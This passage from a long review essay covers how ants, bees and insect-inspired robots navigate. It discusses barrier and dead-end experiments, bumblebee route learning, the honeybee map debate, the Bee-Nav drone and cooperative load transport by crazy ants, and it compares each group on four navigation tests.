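The mechanism doesn't explain everything. In Lionetti, Deeti and colleagues' *Resolving conflict between aversive and appetitive learning of views* (2023), an experimenter caught bull ants in a strip between their nest and a foraging tree and held them for 10 seconds. Over four round trips, 13 of 15 ants caught in both directions avoided the strip or turned back at least once. The same was true of 12 of 15 caught only on the way out and 7 of 15 caught only on the way home, but of none of the 15 left alone. Even ants caught only on the way home showed more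 avoidance on the way out. On the way home, ants scanned more after the strip than before it, the reverse of what aversive views should cause. Lionetti and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that homing ants, which travelled in morning light, risked capture to escape predators sooner.

### Learning to pass a visible barrier

Bull ants also have trouble with obstacles they can touch. *Myrmecia midas* is a nocturnal Australian species that climbs eucalyptus trees to forage and steers mainly by sight. In *Detour learning ability and the effect of novel sensory cues on learning* (2021), Islam, Deeti and colleagues fixed a paper barrier halfway round a trunk, a metre above the ground, on the side where the ants usually climbed. On the first trip, 46% of 104 ants failed to get past it. By the eighth trip, 2% failed.

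The first successful climbs took two to three times as long as normal ones. By the fifth, the ants were about as fast as before and their paths were as straight. They now veered off 10 to 20 centimetres above the ground, well before the paper, and all but two always used the same side. Islam and colleagues distinguish this gradual improvement from spatial reasoning, in which an animal would inspect the barrier and choose the shortest way on its first trip.

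The researchers then moved the barrier half a metre higher, cut a 20-centimetre gap in it, and finally removed it. Most ants kept to their learned path each time, and even with the barrier gone they headed for where its edge had been. Trained mice can also keep taking a detour they no longer need. The ants' behaviour here is harder to reconcile with planning than the covered-trap result, because the change was visible. However, the ants turned aside near the foot of the tree and may not have noticed it.

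Ants sometimes fail to get past an obstacle even when they don't need to go round it. Islam, Deeti and colleagues (2021), in *Minding the gap*, released bull ants a metre from a 50-centimetre gap between two large black screens and gave them four minutes to reach it. The gap lay on the straight line to the nest, and every ant passed that point when there were no screens. With the screens up, many failed on their first trip, and on less familiar ground a substantial minority still failed on their third. On the first trip with screens, the ants set off in no common direction. They probably failed because the screens hid the view they steered by.

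Ants do not always need a bad experience to learn. *Phobic responses of bull ants (Myrmecia midas) to odours introduced on their foraging route* reports a test in which researchers put lavender oil on the ants' tree. On the first day 14 of 16 ants went around the oil, but by the third day 14 walked over it.

### Reusing a learned turn

An ant that has learned a way past an obstacle can remember the turn it made there. Collett, Collett and Wehner (2001), in *The Guidance of Desert Ants by Extended Landmarks*, trained *C. fortis* on a route round a barrier and then tested the ants at a similar barrier on different ground. When the test barrier was rotated 45 degrees from its training orientation, the ants' courses beyond it rotated by almost the same angle, so they weren't holding a compass direction.

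That barrier was a conspicuous black wall, so the ants could have steered by looking at it. The result was the same with a sand-coloured, V-shaped barrier 5 centimetres high, which ants could no longer see once they had rounded its end. Ants without a home vector still turned by about the learned angle relative to their path along the barrier. They seemed to follow a short routine of running along the barrier for about 5 metres, turning by about 74 degrees at the end, and keeping going.

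Even after long training, ants never headed straight for the end of this low barrier. They ran to a point near the tip of the V, which faced them, and then followed the side. An ant that planned its route from the barrier's layout could have saved distance by heading straight for the end. With the black wall, most ants did head straight for the end, probably because they could see it.

Freire, Oberweiser and colleagues (2025), in *How a salt pan ant Cataglyphis fortis navigates artificially complex environments*, found that ants often made the same turn at different places that looked alike. They sent 30 ants through a channel with two identical junctions, where each ant could pass on the left or the right. Each ant made ten round trips. On more than 55% of trips, the ant made four left turns or four right turns, two going out and two coming back. The ants may have been responding to the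 look of the junction, but some may simply favour one side.

In the same study, five ants ran home through a maze of eight barriers. Each ant largely repeated its own route over five runs, but the routes differed a lot between ants. The simulation in *Ant visual route navigation* shows how such habits could begin. The simulated ant first uses its home vector and a rule for avoiding obstacles to find a safe, fairly direct route. It can then retrace that route from remembered views, without the vector. Small differences on the first trip could therefore become lasting differences between ants.

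### A trail that ants can't learn to avoid

Some rules are harder to change through experience than others. The black garden ant *Lasius niger* follows trails of pheromone, a chemical that nestmates lay on the way to food, without having to learn to. In *Hard limits to cognitive flexibility*, Wenig, Bach and Czaczkes (2021) punished ants for following the trail. In a Y-shaped maze, the arm with the trail led to bitter quinine, and in a second experiment also to an electric shock. The unmarked arm led to sugar, and the two arms swapped sides irregularly.

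At first the ants chose the sugar arm about 6.5% of the time. Within about ten trips they reached 50%, and they stayed there through trip 25. They had learned to ignore the trail but not to avoid it. Most began to pick the same side every time and correct themselves when they were wrong, which got them to the sugar faster than following the trail had.

The ants could learn to avoid a smell. After a single punishment on an arm marked with lemon odour, all 12 ants chose correctly on every later trip. A habit of choosing one side also didn't explain why ants kept following punished trails. On a straight runway, where there were no sides to choose between, ants slowed down over repeated punishments but still ran faster along a punished trail than along an unmarked path to sugar.

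The limit may not be absolute. After trip 25, in a test without food or punishment, ants in the shock experiment spent 78% of their time on the unmarked arm. But on normal trips they never acted on whatever they had learned, whereas an animal that compared where the two arms led would have taken the unmarked one.

### The ant's results on the four tests

| Test | Result | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
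| Displacement | Partial pass | Ants get home if familiar views or a correct home vector guide them, but otherwise may run to the wrong place and search there |
| New obstacle | Pass at simple barriers, with many failures | Desert ants corrected their course after a wide barrier; 46% of bull ants failed at their first barrier |
| Dead end | No prompt escape | Ants took from one minute to tens of minutes to leave the pit |
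| Changed goal or route | Mixed | Ants left an empty feeder for another site, but most kept a detour they no longer needed |

The pit is an imperfect dead-end test because its exit led towards the nest and the ants couldn't see it beforehand. A U-shaped barrier with its closed end towards the nest would be a better test. The pit does show that an ant can get out of a trap by moving about until it finds the exit, and that some ants then learn to stay out.

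The mixed result on the fourth test probably depends on what the ant experiences after the change. An ant that returns to an empty feeder immediately finds no food, which weakens the habit. An ant that takes a detour it no longer needs still gets home, so nothing weakens the habit and it never finds out that the straight route is open.

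## Bees on foraging routes and the drones that copy them

A homing ant has one place to reach, but a bumblebee may have to visit several flowers to collect a full load of nectar, and the order of its visits affects how far it flies. Mathematicians call the task of finding the shortest round trip the travelling salesman problem. Five flowers allow 120 possible orders, and ten allow more than 3.6 million. An animal with a map and the ability to look ahead could compare some of these orders before it left the nest.

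### How bumblebees shorten a round trip

In *Radar Tracking and Motion-Sensitive Cameras on Flowers*, Lihoreau, Raine and colleagues (2012) set out five artificial flowers in a pentagon with 50-metre sides, too far apart for a bee to see one flower from the next. Each flower held a fifth of what a bee can carry. The team tested seven bees, one at a time, for about seven hours each.

An inexperienced bee flew 1,953 metres on its first trip. Near the end of training, five experienced bees averaged 458 metres; the shortest possible trip was 312. Each of the seven bees came to favour one of the two shortest orders, clockwise or anticlockwise round the pentagon. That order first appeared after about 18 trips on average.

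Three simple explanations failed to account for the bees' routes. The bees didn't always fly to the nearest unvisited flower, which would have taken them round the edge of the pentagon. They made other moves on 52% of the trips that included all five flowers. They also didn't keep to the order in which they had discovered the flowers. Plain trial and error, in which a bee shuffles the order of a few flowers and keeps the change if the trip is shorter, would have been too slow, taking about 100 trips to find the best order.

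The rule that did fit adjusts how likely a bee is to fly each leg of the trip. A simulated bee chooses each next stop by chance, and nearby flowers start out more likely. After a trip to all the flowers, it adds up the straight-line distances between its stops and compares the total with the shortest trip it remembers. If the new trip was shorter, every leg in it becomes more likely by the same factor, which was 2 in the simulation. In *A Simple Iterative Model Accurately Captures Complex Trapline Formation by Bumblebees*, Reynolds, Lihoreau and Chittka (2013) also applied this increase when a trip equalled the shortest one, so that repeating the best route strengthens it.

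To show how the rule would work in the pentagon, we can number the flowers 1 to 5 in order round the edge, with 1 and 5 nearest the nest. We assume that a bee at flower 2 is at first equally likely to go on to flower 3 or flower 4, and we ignore its other options.

| Trip | Order | Length | Compared with the record | Chance of going from 2 to 3 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1-2-4-3-5 | 374 m | Sets the record | 50% |
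| 2 | 1-4-2-3-5 | 405 m | Longer | 50% |
| 3 | 1-2-3-4-5 | 312 m | Shorter | 67% |
| 4 | 1-2-3-4-5 | 312 m | Equal | 80% |

The bee flew from 2 to 3 on its second trip, but it became no more likely to repeat that leg because the whole trip was long. The bee compares only trips it has already flown, so it isn't looking ahead.

The simulated bees matched the real ones on six measures, including how many trips they needed and how often they returned to empty flowers. This match is limited evidence for the rule, because Lihoreau and colleagues had built it from the same bees' flights. Reynolds and colleagues then found that the rule also fitted results from other experiments, but they had to lower the factor from 2 to about 1.1 for flowers only a few metres apart. They suggest that bees have less reason to improve a route when a detour adds little to the flight.

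### Where the rule does badly

The rule of always flying to the nearest unvisited flower can make a bee's route longer than necessary. For example, suppose four flowers are at the corners of a rectangle 25 metres wide and 50 metres long. The nest is 50 metres from both corners at one end, and a fifth flower is 50 metres from both corners at the other. Flying round the outside takes six legs of 50 metres, or 300 metres. A bee that follows the rule crosses the width of the rectangle twice and has a long flight home from the fifth flower, for a total of about 347 metres.

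Woodgate, Makinson and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous Radar Tracking Illustrates the Development of Multi-destination Routes of Bumblebees*, tested bees on a layout with this kind of conflict. Only one of six bees ever visited the flowers in the shortest order, on 15 of its 47 trips, and two never found all the flowers. The orders the bees chose got no shorter, but they still cut their average flight from 1,016 to 539 metres over the first day by exploring less and flying straighter.

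Reynolds and colleagues simulated a harder layout of ten flowers, and none of 100 model bees had a stable shortest route after 65 trips. None of the five real bees that other researchers had tested on that layout found one either. Within a day, the model bees usually kept switching among a shrinking set of routes rather than settling on a poor one. With 20 flowers scattered at random, about 98.5% of the best routes they found could have been shortened by swapping two flowers.

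Established routes are also slow to change. When Lihoreau and colleagues removed one flower and put a new one elsewhere, the three bees they tracked kept visiting the empty spot and also made slow loops into new parts of the field. One bee found the new flower on its first trip after the change and included it in a new shortest route by the third. The other two hadn't found it after eight trips.

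### Do honeybees have a map?

Building these routes doesn't require a cognitive map, but honeybees do something that looks more like map use. *The Waggle Dance as an Intended Flight* describes the standard experiment. Researchers catch a bee as it leaves a feeder for home, carry it in a dark box to another part of the area it has explored, and track it by radar. Like a displaced ant, the bee first follows its home vector from the feeder and then searches. It then flies straight for several hundred metres, either to the hive or to the feeder and then the hive, although it can see neither when it sets off.

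Cruse and Wehner's mapless model can explain that last flight. In the model, a bee stores a home vector for each landmark it knows, and when it recognises two landmarks, it can fly the average of their vectors. Cheeseman, Millar and colleagues (2014) tested this explanation in *Way-finding in displaced clock-shifted bees proves bees use a cognitive map*. A bee uses the sun to find the direction of a stored vector, and its internal clock to allow for the sun's movement. If its clock is wrong, every stored vector should send it the wrong way, but it should still be able to get the right direction from a map of the terrain.

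The team put bees under anaesthetic for six hours, which set their internal clocks back, and released them on flat ground with almost no visible skyline. On the first part of the flight, their average heading was 62 degrees away from that of untreated bees. Both groups then flew towards the hive. Nineteen of 24 treated bees got home, compared with 11 of 13 untreated ones, and the two groups' homing flights didn't differ measurably in time or distance.

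With so few bees, a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed. Cheeseman and colleagues' own analysis favoured "no effect" over a wide range of possible effects by about 3.5 to 1, but the odds were almost even between "no effect" and the treatment lowering the rate of return by at most 20%. The result still counts against vectors tied to the sun, which should have sent the treated bees badly astray.

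In the letter *Still no convincing evidence for cognitive map use by honeybees*, Cheung, Collett and colleagues (2014) objected that the experiment had left out view memory, which can guide an insect without the sun. They used a computer to reconstruct the skyline around the site at roughly the resolution of a bee's vision. They then compared the view from the feeder, facing the hive, with the views from two release points. At both points, the direction with the best match was close to that of the hive.

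However, those two release points came from Cheeseman and colleagues' second experiment, where a row of bushes was visible and even the treated bees set off in much the same direction as the untreated ones. Cheung and colleagues published no such comparison for the flat site where the clock shift had made a difference, though they point out that a flying bee also sees the ground below. They also question the clock shift itself. The anaesthetic may have erased the home vector instead, and a shifted clock should have sent the bees in the same direction as the feeder they already knew.

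Fred Dyer, one of the signatories, told Scientific American that the experiment was good evidence that the bees were not adding up sun-based vectors, but that it had not convinced him they had a map.

The two sides have not agreed since. *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees*, a later review from the group behind the clock-shift experiment, still concludes that the bees found their way home using ground features whose position relative to the hive they had learned. *The internal maps of insects* (Webb, 2019) finds that separate memories for vectors and views can explain most of the behaviour, although some evidence may point to a more integrated map.

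More recently, Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024) found in *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee* that walking bumblebees can keep several vectors in long-term memory and recall them at a familiar place. A bee would need both abilities to build a map from vectors, but it could have both without placing all its vectors in one layout. *Unpacking the navigation toolbox* treats such a collection of vectors as something between separate memories and a full map. Patel and colleagues continue the dispute over vector memories in their *Reply to Zhang et al* (2025).

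To settle the matter, an experiment would have to test bees where the explanations predict different flight directions. Researchers could record the panorama across a site and calculate where view matching would lead a bee from each point. They would then release bees with shifted clocks at a familiar place where view matching, sun-based vectors and a map would each lead in a different direction. They would also need separate evidence that the home vector survives the anaesthetic. If the bees still flew straight to the hive, neither vectors nor views could easily explain it.

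### Bee-Nav, a drone with two of the insect's rules

Researchers can also find out what simple rules can do by building them into a machine. Honeybees make short learning flights around the hive before they begin to forage. In *Efficient robot navigation inspired by honeybee learning flights*, Ou, Hagenaars and colleagues (2026) gave a small drone a version of this behaviour and called the method Bee-Nav.

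1. The drone flies widening loops around its home, taking panoramic pictures. Path integration labels each picture with the direction and distance home. If the drone is 3 metres north of home and facing east, for example, the label is "3 metres to the right".
2. A small neural network learns to produce the label from the picture.
3. The drone flies out on a set course and comes straight back by path integration.
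4. When its own position record puts it at home, it switches to the network. It takes a picture, turns in the direction the network gives, moves a short step and repeats.

The drone's steps get shorter as it approaches home. In normal conditions, each step is 13% of the estimated distance home plus 10 centimetres, so the drone moves 75 centimetres when the estimate is 5 metres. The network doesn't have to be very accurate, because a short step still brings the drone closer if its heading is less than 90 degrees off.

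The smaller of the team's two networks has 868 adjustable numbers and takes up 3.4 kilobytes, and the larger takes up 42.3 kilobytes. Detailed navigation maps of even modest areas take hundreds of megabytes. A network can be this small because it has to cover only the area where path integration might leave the drone. For the drone's typical errors, that area was 3.84% of the total flight area in simulations.

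In four indoor and outdoor settings, the drone came within half a metre of home on every flight with an outward leg of 30 to 110 metres. On a large open field, with outward legs of 200 to 330 metres, it succeeded on four of five flights in light wind and two of four in strong wind. It once flew 600 metres out and came back along an almost straight path of 150 metres. Sun glare and wind caused most of the failures. The wind tilted the drone by up to 30 degrees and distorted its view. Because the field had so few features, the team placed objects near home as landmarks and used the larger network.

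The journal's published *Peer Review File* describes further limits. One referee pointed out that in the first version of the study, a laptop on the ground had trained the drone's network. The team then added tests in which the drone trained the network on board. These worked in a 10-by-10-metre arena, but the long flights still relied on the laptop. Another referee noted that there were few real flights.

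If an obstacle blocks the way ahead, the drone turns to whichever side is clear, flies a short distance and faces its target again. If all three directions it checks are blocked, it makes a bigger turn, flies on and tries again. It doesn't compare routes, so a deep U-shaped barrier could turn it back repeatedly. In simulated forests, the network brought the drone home from everywhere inside the learned area. Farther out, the drone sometimes got stuck beside trees that blocked its view. It has no search walk like the ant's, but Ou and colleagues suggest adding one for cases where the network fails.

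Bee-Nav doesn't resolve the map dispute. It has no map, but unlike honeybees, it can't find its way home after being displaced. If someone carried the drone several hundred metres, path integration would take it to the wrong place, and its network would not have been trained on the surroundings there.

### A robot that decides when to look around

Ou and colleagues fixed the pattern of the drone's learning flight in advance, but ants' learning walks change with experience, growing longer and straighter with fewer pauses to look around. In *Emergent Control of Ant Learning Walks in a Mobile Robot*, Misiek, Philippides and colleagues (2026) tested whether one signal could produce these changes in a 15-kilogram wheeled robot. The signal is the angle between two estimates of the direction home, one from path integration and one from remembered views.

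If the two estimates agree to within 25 degrees, the robot drives outward. Otherwise it circles the nest. At each reading, the robot also adds the disagreement to a running total, with 180 degrees counting as 1. When the total passes 15, the robot turns a full circle on the spot, stores a few views and resets the total. A steady disagreement of 90 degrees would trigger this after about 30 readings. The robot keeps a second total for the whole walk and goes home when that total reaches 200. As the robot learns, the estimates agree more often, so it stops less often and goes farther.

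The team ran the experiment six times, starting each time with an empty memory. Between the first walk and the fifth or later ones, the robot's farthest distance from the nest rose from 4.2 to 15.2 metres on average, and its full turns fell from 6.7 to 2.8 a minute. In tests where it had only views to guide it, the centre of its search moved from 13.9 to 1.8 metres from the nest. The method worked even though path integration often mislabelled views close to the nest. Almost a third of the views stored within a metre of the nest had labels more than 90 degrees wrong, but the errors tended to cancel out over many views.

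After every walk, the experimenter still had to put the robot back exactly on the nest and reset its position record. The robot also had no rule for switching from learning walks to foraging, a switch that ants make.

### Bees and drones on the four tests

| Test | Bees | Bee-Nav drone |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Most displaced honeybees got home, by means still in dispute | Pass inside the learned area |
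| New obstacle | Not tested in these studies | Pass at simple obstacles such as screens and poles |
| Dead end | Not tested in these studies | Some simulated runs got stuck beside trees |
| Changed goal or route | Bumblebees kept visiting the spot where a flower had been; one of three found the new flower | Not tested; it has a single fixed home |

A working robot proves that its rules are enough to produce the behaviour, given its body, its surroundings and whatever help its builders provide. Building one is a harder test than running a simulation, which can leave out glare, wind and slipping wheels. But a working robot doesn't prove that bees or ants use the same rules. Misiek and colleagues mention a rival model in which the familiarity of the view controls the learning walk. That model also reproduces several features of real walks.

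Ou and colleagues compared their method with radar tracks of honeybees. If bees learn views from imperfect path integration, their flights home should be somewhat winding near the hive, and the tracks fit that pattern. Other causes could produce the same winding, so Ou and colleagues propose interfering with bees' path integration during the learning flights. If bees learn the way the drone does, this should change their later flights home.

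## Ant teams carrying a load past obstacles

Desert ants carry their food home alone, but longhorn crazy ants (*Paratrechina longicornis*) often carry it in teams, which biologists call cooperative transport. A worker is about 3 millimetres long, and a team can haul a piece of food about 350 times as heavy as one ant. Unlike a lone ant, a team may get its load stuck at a gap that each carrier could walk through by itself.

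### How a team steers

Gelblum, Pinkoviezky and colleagues filmed teams of ants carrying ring-shaped loads towards the nest (*Ant groups optimally amplify the effect of transiently informed individuals*, 2015). The ants hardly ever push. Those at the front of the load tend to pull, and those at the back tend to lift, which reduces friction with the ground.

Ants that have just taken hold of the load steer it. A free ant knows the way to the nest, and for several seconds after it grips the load, the load heads home more accurately. The newcomer's influence then fades, probably because the load blocks its antennae. The researchers estimated that about one ant is steering at any moment, based on how long newcomers steer and how often they arrive. No single ant leads throughout. Most loads had at least one ant that held on for the whole trip, but these ants were no better aligned with the load's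 motion than the others. The load's direction also isn't an average of all the carriers' preferences, since the positions of the ants around the load barely predicted where it went.

Researchers also moved a load, with its carriers still attached, to a clean board with no free ants nearby. The ants kept carrying it, but in no consistent direction. Without free ants, the carriers can coordinate but can't find the nest.

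Ron, Pinkoviezky and colleagues (2018), in *Bi-stability in cooperative transport by ants in the presence of obstacles*, describe the coordination with two rates. Let *u* be the team's total pull, measured along the direction in which a particular ant can pull. It is positive for an ant at the front and negative for an ant at the back. A lifting ant starts to pull at the rate

*k* exp(*u*/*F*)

and a pulling ant starts to lift at the rate

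*k* exp(−*u*/*F*)

Here *k* is the basic rate of switching, and *F* measures how strongly an ant ignores the others. At these two rates, an ant spends a share 1/(1 + exp(−2*u*/*F*)) of its time pulling. If *u* equals *F* at the front and −*F* at the back, an ant at the front pulls 88% of the time and one at the back 12%. The front ants' pull keeps the load moving in their direction, which keeps them pulling.

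If *F* is very high, the ants ignore one another and end up in a tug of war. If *F* is very low, they conform so strongly that a newcomer can't turn the load. Adding ants has much the same effect as lowering *F*, because each ant then feels a larger total force. This suggests that a medium-sized team should respond best to a newcomer.

In *Maximal response to a mechanical leader at critical group size*, Chatterjee, Tzook and colleagues (2025) tested this with a robot in the newcomer's role. They attached the load to a hinged rod, so the ants could carry it only along an arc, and the robot sometimes pushed it against its direction of travel. For pushes about as strong as two or three ants, they compared the load's position five seconds after the push with its position without a push. The difference was largest for teams of 15 to 20 ants, about the usual size in nature. Teams of two to four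 responded but soon lost the new direction, and teams of 50 to 60 mostly kept going as before.

### Walls and dead ends

In *Collective strategy for obstacle navigation during cooperative transport by ants*, McCreery, Dix and colleagues (2016) tested whether crazy ants can escape an obstacle by moving away from the nest, which the desert ants' pit did not test. They let a team carry a piece of tuna at least 10 centimetres and then put a Lego obstacle in its path. The obstacle was a straight wall, a cul-de-sac with its closed end towards the nest, or a cul-de-sac whose exit the researchers shut once the team was inside.

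| Obstacle | Trials | Teams that got past | Average time | Path length compared with following the edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 22 | 22 | 1 minute | 2.5 times |
| Cul-de-sac | 19 | 19 | 6 minutes | 6.3 times |
| Closed trap | 20 | No way out | Stopped after 12 minutes | – |

At the wall, teams quickly picked a side and moved along the edge, but 14 of the 22 later changed direction. *Emergent oscillations assist obstacle negotiation during ant cooperative transport* attributes these swings to a conflict between two pulls. Some ants pull towards the nest, while others pull whichever way the load is already moving. When the wall blocks the way to the nest, the ants that follow the load's motion keep it sliding sideways until the pull towards the nest brings it back. The team gets free if a swing carries the load past the end of the wall, and no ant has to sense the wall for this to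 happen.

Sideways swings aren't enough to get a team out of a cul-de-sac, because the side walls stop them. The teams stayed near the back wall at first, but the longer they were stuck, the farther they tended to move away from the nest before turning back. McCreery and colleagues found this trend even though they excluded the final run, in which each team escaped.

A simple calculation shows why longer runs help. Suppose a team has to back up 5 centimetres to get out, and its run lengths vary around an average according to a gamma distribution, the type of curve that McCreery and colleagues fitted to the real runs. With a scale of 1 centimetre, chosen only for illustration, the chance that a run is long enough changes as follows:

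| Average backward run | Chance that a run exceeds 5 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 cm | 0.7% |
| 2 cm | 4% |
| 4 cm | 27% |

A team could stay stuck in a deep pocket for a very long time if its runs never got longer. If the runs keep growing, they eventually exceed the depth of any pocket, without the team needing to know that depth. Once out, the team also has to drift sideways, or it will head straight back in. It makes sense to start with short runs because long ones would waste time at a simple wall.

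The drawback of this flexibility is that the ants take long detours. A robot can escape such a pocket without wandering if it follows the obstacle's edge until it is closer to its goal than it has ever been, but it must be able to estimate its distance from the goal. The ants' paths were far too long for them to have been using that rule.

It isn't clear what makes the backward runs grow. McCreery and colleagues looked at the last turn before each of the 19 escapes. A new ant had just joined in six cases and an ant had just left in two, but the researchers could see no cause in the other 11. Carriers may sometimes turn the load at random, or they may respond to contact with free ants.

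Teams in the closed trap slowed down almost immediately and stood still 24% of the time, compared with less than 2% in the cul-de-sac. Their backward runs got shorter instead of longer. Closing the exit also kept free ants out, and McCreery and colleagues suggest that carriers notice when they meet fewer nestmates. If so, the carriers may have been reacting to this rather than recognising that there was no way out.

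Very large teams can fail at a dead end that smaller ones escape. In 2015, Gelblum and colleagues blocked the way with a U-shaped barrier that had a slit for single ants. Teams carrying a ring of 1 centimetre radius got past the barrier, but a ring of 4 centimetres radius, which has room for more than 100 ants, stayed stuck. The experiment had only 11 trials in total, but the result fits the robot experiment, in which large teams did not respond to most pushes.

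### Labyrinths of cubes

Natural ground has many obstacles of different shapes, and a team may leave one dead end and enter another. In *Ant collective cognition allows for efficient navigation through disordered environments* (2020), Gelblum, Fonio and colleagues scattered small cubes at random over a board 70 centimetres long and 50 wide. Single ants could easily pass between the cubes, but their load, a ring of 1 centimetre radius, often could not. A team solved the maze if it got the ring to the nest side within 8 minutes. On an empty board, teams took less than a minute and a half on average.

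The researchers measured difficulty by coverage, the share of the board that the centre of the ring couldn't enter. Teams solved mazes with up to 55% coverage. At about 60%, the cubes begin to join into barriers across the whole board, and the share of solvable mazes drops sharply. The ants therefore came close to the limit of what was possible, although they became slower and failed more often as the cubes got denser.

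Gelblum and colleagues compared the ants with simulated loads that moved by simpler rules, to test how much of the ants' behaviour those rules could reproduce. In one simulation, a biased random walk, the load moved a millimetre at each step, with a probability of about 47% towards the nest and about 18% in each of the other three directions. It could get stuck at almost any cube.

The "pinball" model was a better comparison. It treats the load as a ring falling through a field of pegs while random forces jostle it, with the direction of the nest replacing gravity. The ring rolls around single cubes, as real loads do. Gelblum and colleagues set the strength of the pull and the jostling to match ants on an empty board, then ran the model on the same mazes. It did about as well as the ants when cubes were sparse. As more cubes joined into pockets, the ants did better than the model, until the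 mazes became so dense that both did badly.

The ants' escapes from pockets differed from those in the pinball model. Gelblum and colleagues defined a pocket's depth as the length of the shortest way out from its deepest point. Up to a depth of around 10 centimetres, the distance the ants travelled to escape grew in proportion to the depth. In the pinball model it grew faster, because the ring escaped only after a rare run of jolts that happened to push it out.

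The researchers tried versions of the model in which getting stuck changed how the load jostled for a while or sent it in a new random direction, but neither version matched the ants. McCreery and colleagues' lengthening backward runs are a similar reaction to being stuck, so they may explain why teams eventually escape but not how they cross a whole labyrinth so quickly.

### What the free ants add

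Free ants walk around the load and reach places that its carriers can't sense. In a pocket with no way out for the load, about 99% of the ants in the area stayed within 10 centimetres of it. Gelblum and colleagues took this distance as an upper limit on the team's sensing range. A free ant that has come round an obstacle can grip the load and pull it back the way the ant came. When the researchers stopped ants from entering a pocket by such detours, the team explored less of it.

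The researchers then gave the pinball model a sensing range. If the load advanced less than 2 millimetres in three seconds, the program classified it as stuck. It then searched along the edge of the obstacle up to 10 centimetres in each direction, chose the way out closer to the nest direction, and pulled the load that way for about four and a half seconds. With this addition, the model almost matched the ants. Shorter ranges made it worse, and longer ones made no difference.

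The model had an advantage over real ants because the program worked out these directions in advance from a picture of the maze. Its success shows that information from within 10 centimetres would be enough to explain most of the ants' lead, but it doesn't show how the ants get that information or choose between routes.

Free ants can also mislead the team. Ron and colleagues gave ants a load behind a barrier with an opening too narrow for the load. Free ants marked trails from the load to the opening, and newcomers kept pulling towards the opening. The load sometimes stayed nearby and sometimes made long trips sideways. In the model, chance changes in the carriers' forces were enough to switch the load between these two behaviours. If the barrier had an end, a long trip could take the load round it, even though the newcomers were pulling the wrong way.

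Researchers disagree about how much the trails matter. McCreery and colleagues saw none of the halting steps that ants make when they lay a recruitment trail, and concluded that the free ants weren't marking a way round the obstacles. Ron and colleagues, and later work from the same laboratory, treat local trails as part of how the team navigates.

### Why a short range is enough

A team with a sensing range of 10 centimetres can find its way through most random mazes because large pockets are rare in them. The mathematics comes from percolation theory, which studies when randomly placed gaps connect to form a path. If a maze is open enough to have a path through it, the chance of meeting an obstacle falls exponentially with the obstacle's size.

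Suppose that, at any point on the straight line home, the chance of an obstacle larger than *s* is about exp(−*s*/*c*), where *c* is a constant. On a line *d* steps long, the expected number of such obstacles is roughly

*d* exp(−*s*/*c*)

This falls below one when *s* is greater than *c* ln *d*. The range needed to see round nearly every obstacle therefore grows only with the logarithm of the distance, so each doubling of the distance adds about 0.7*c*.

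Gelblum and colleagues proved that a walker with a range of this kind can cross a random grid along a path close to the shortest. It looks at every path within its range that leads a certain distance closer to the goal, takes the shortest and repeats. In simulations on grids 70,000 steps long, this method was more than 200 times faster than a biased random walk.

That walker looks ahead, comparing paths before it moves. The proof shows that in random terrain, looking a short distance ahead can work nearly as well as planning the whole trip. Crazy ants may get a similar benefit without comparing paths internally, because free ants walk the possible routes and the team then tries some of them with the load.

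The researchers also used the proof to estimate what range the ants should have. These ants forage over about 10 metres, or 1,000 steps of a centimetre. The base-2 logarithm of 1,000 is about 10, which would give a range of 10 centimetres if the constant in front of the logarithm were 1. In the simulations the constant was 20, which would give 2 metres. Gelblum and colleagues say that these figures aren't meant to be precise. Better evidence comes from a count of the pockets in the real mazes, which found that 93.6% were less than 10 centimetres deep when coverage was below 55%.

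### The piano-movers puzzle

Random cubes rarely create a problem that requires a long series of moves in the right order. Dreyer, Haluts and colleagues gave ants and people the same problem of this kind, the piano-movers puzzle (*Comparing cooperative geometric puzzle solving in ants versus humans*, 2025). The ants and people had to move a large T-shaped load through chambers joined by narrow slits (Weizmann Institute, *Ants vs. humans*, 2025). Pulling straight towards the exit doesn't work, because the T has to be at the right angle to pass each slit.

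The ants worked alone, in groups of about seven or in groups of about 80, according to IFLScience. People worked alone, in groups of six to nine or in groups of 26, and some groups had to solve the puzzle with limited communication. According to Nautilus, people pulled the load by handles fitted with force meters, so that they would grip it somewhat as ants do.

Ants did better in larger groups, while people did worse. People still did better than ants on average, despite some headlines about ants outsmarting them. Ofer Feinerman, who led the research, told Nautilus that a single person solves the puzzle more easily than a big group of ants. Dreyer and colleagues attribute people's advantage to their understanding of the puzzle, which let them rule out many moves without trying them, as lookahead would.

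The Weizmann Institute's *Collective problem solving ants vs. humans* reports that groups of people who could communicate did about as well as their average member. When communication was restricted, groups chose the most obvious moves because these were the easiest to agree on. Their behaviour became more like the ants', and their results got worse.

Large groups of ants improved because they kept moving in one direction for longer. Under the carriers' rule, no ant has to remember that direction. Ants at the front mostly pull and ants at the back mostly lift, which keeps the load moving the way it was already going. Dreyer and colleagues call this arrangement a short-term memory. After a failed attempt, it can keep the team moving until the load is away from the spot, so the team doesn't immediately make the same attempt again. A lone ant can't form this arrangement, and small teams easily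 lose it.

This memory holds a direction of travel, not failed moves, and it can also hinder the team. A team of about 80 did well at the puzzle, but the team carrying a load with room for more than 100 ants failed at the U-shaped barrier. Persistence probably helps a team keep moving along a wall but gets in the way when the team has to reverse in response to a newcomer pulling the other way.

### Ant teams on the four tests

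| Test | Result | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Pass if free ants are nearby | Without free ants, the load wandered at random |
| New obstacle | Pass | All 22 teams got round a wall at the first meeting |
| Dead end | Pass for ordinary teams, but slowly | All 19 teams left the cul-de-sac; a very large team failed at a U-shaped barrier |
| Changed goal or route | Not tested in these studies | – |

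The load-carrying ants' success at the dead end is much clearer than the desert ants' escape from the pit. But the load-carrying ants took six minutes and wandered a lot, so their success isn't evidence that they planned the way out.

### Whether the goal belongs to the ants or the team

*Connecting cooperative transport by ants with the physics of self-propelled particles* describes a whole carrying team as a single moving agent. The load's path counts as goal pursuit, yet no ant has to steer for the whole trip. Each newcomer supplies the direction to the nest for a few seconds, and the others pull hard enough to move the load that way. The pursuit persists because the team keeps pulling and newcomers keep arriving. Feinerman described a similar division to CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, in which the team's joint motion rolls the load past rocks and individual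 ants' knowledge of the way frees it from dead ends.

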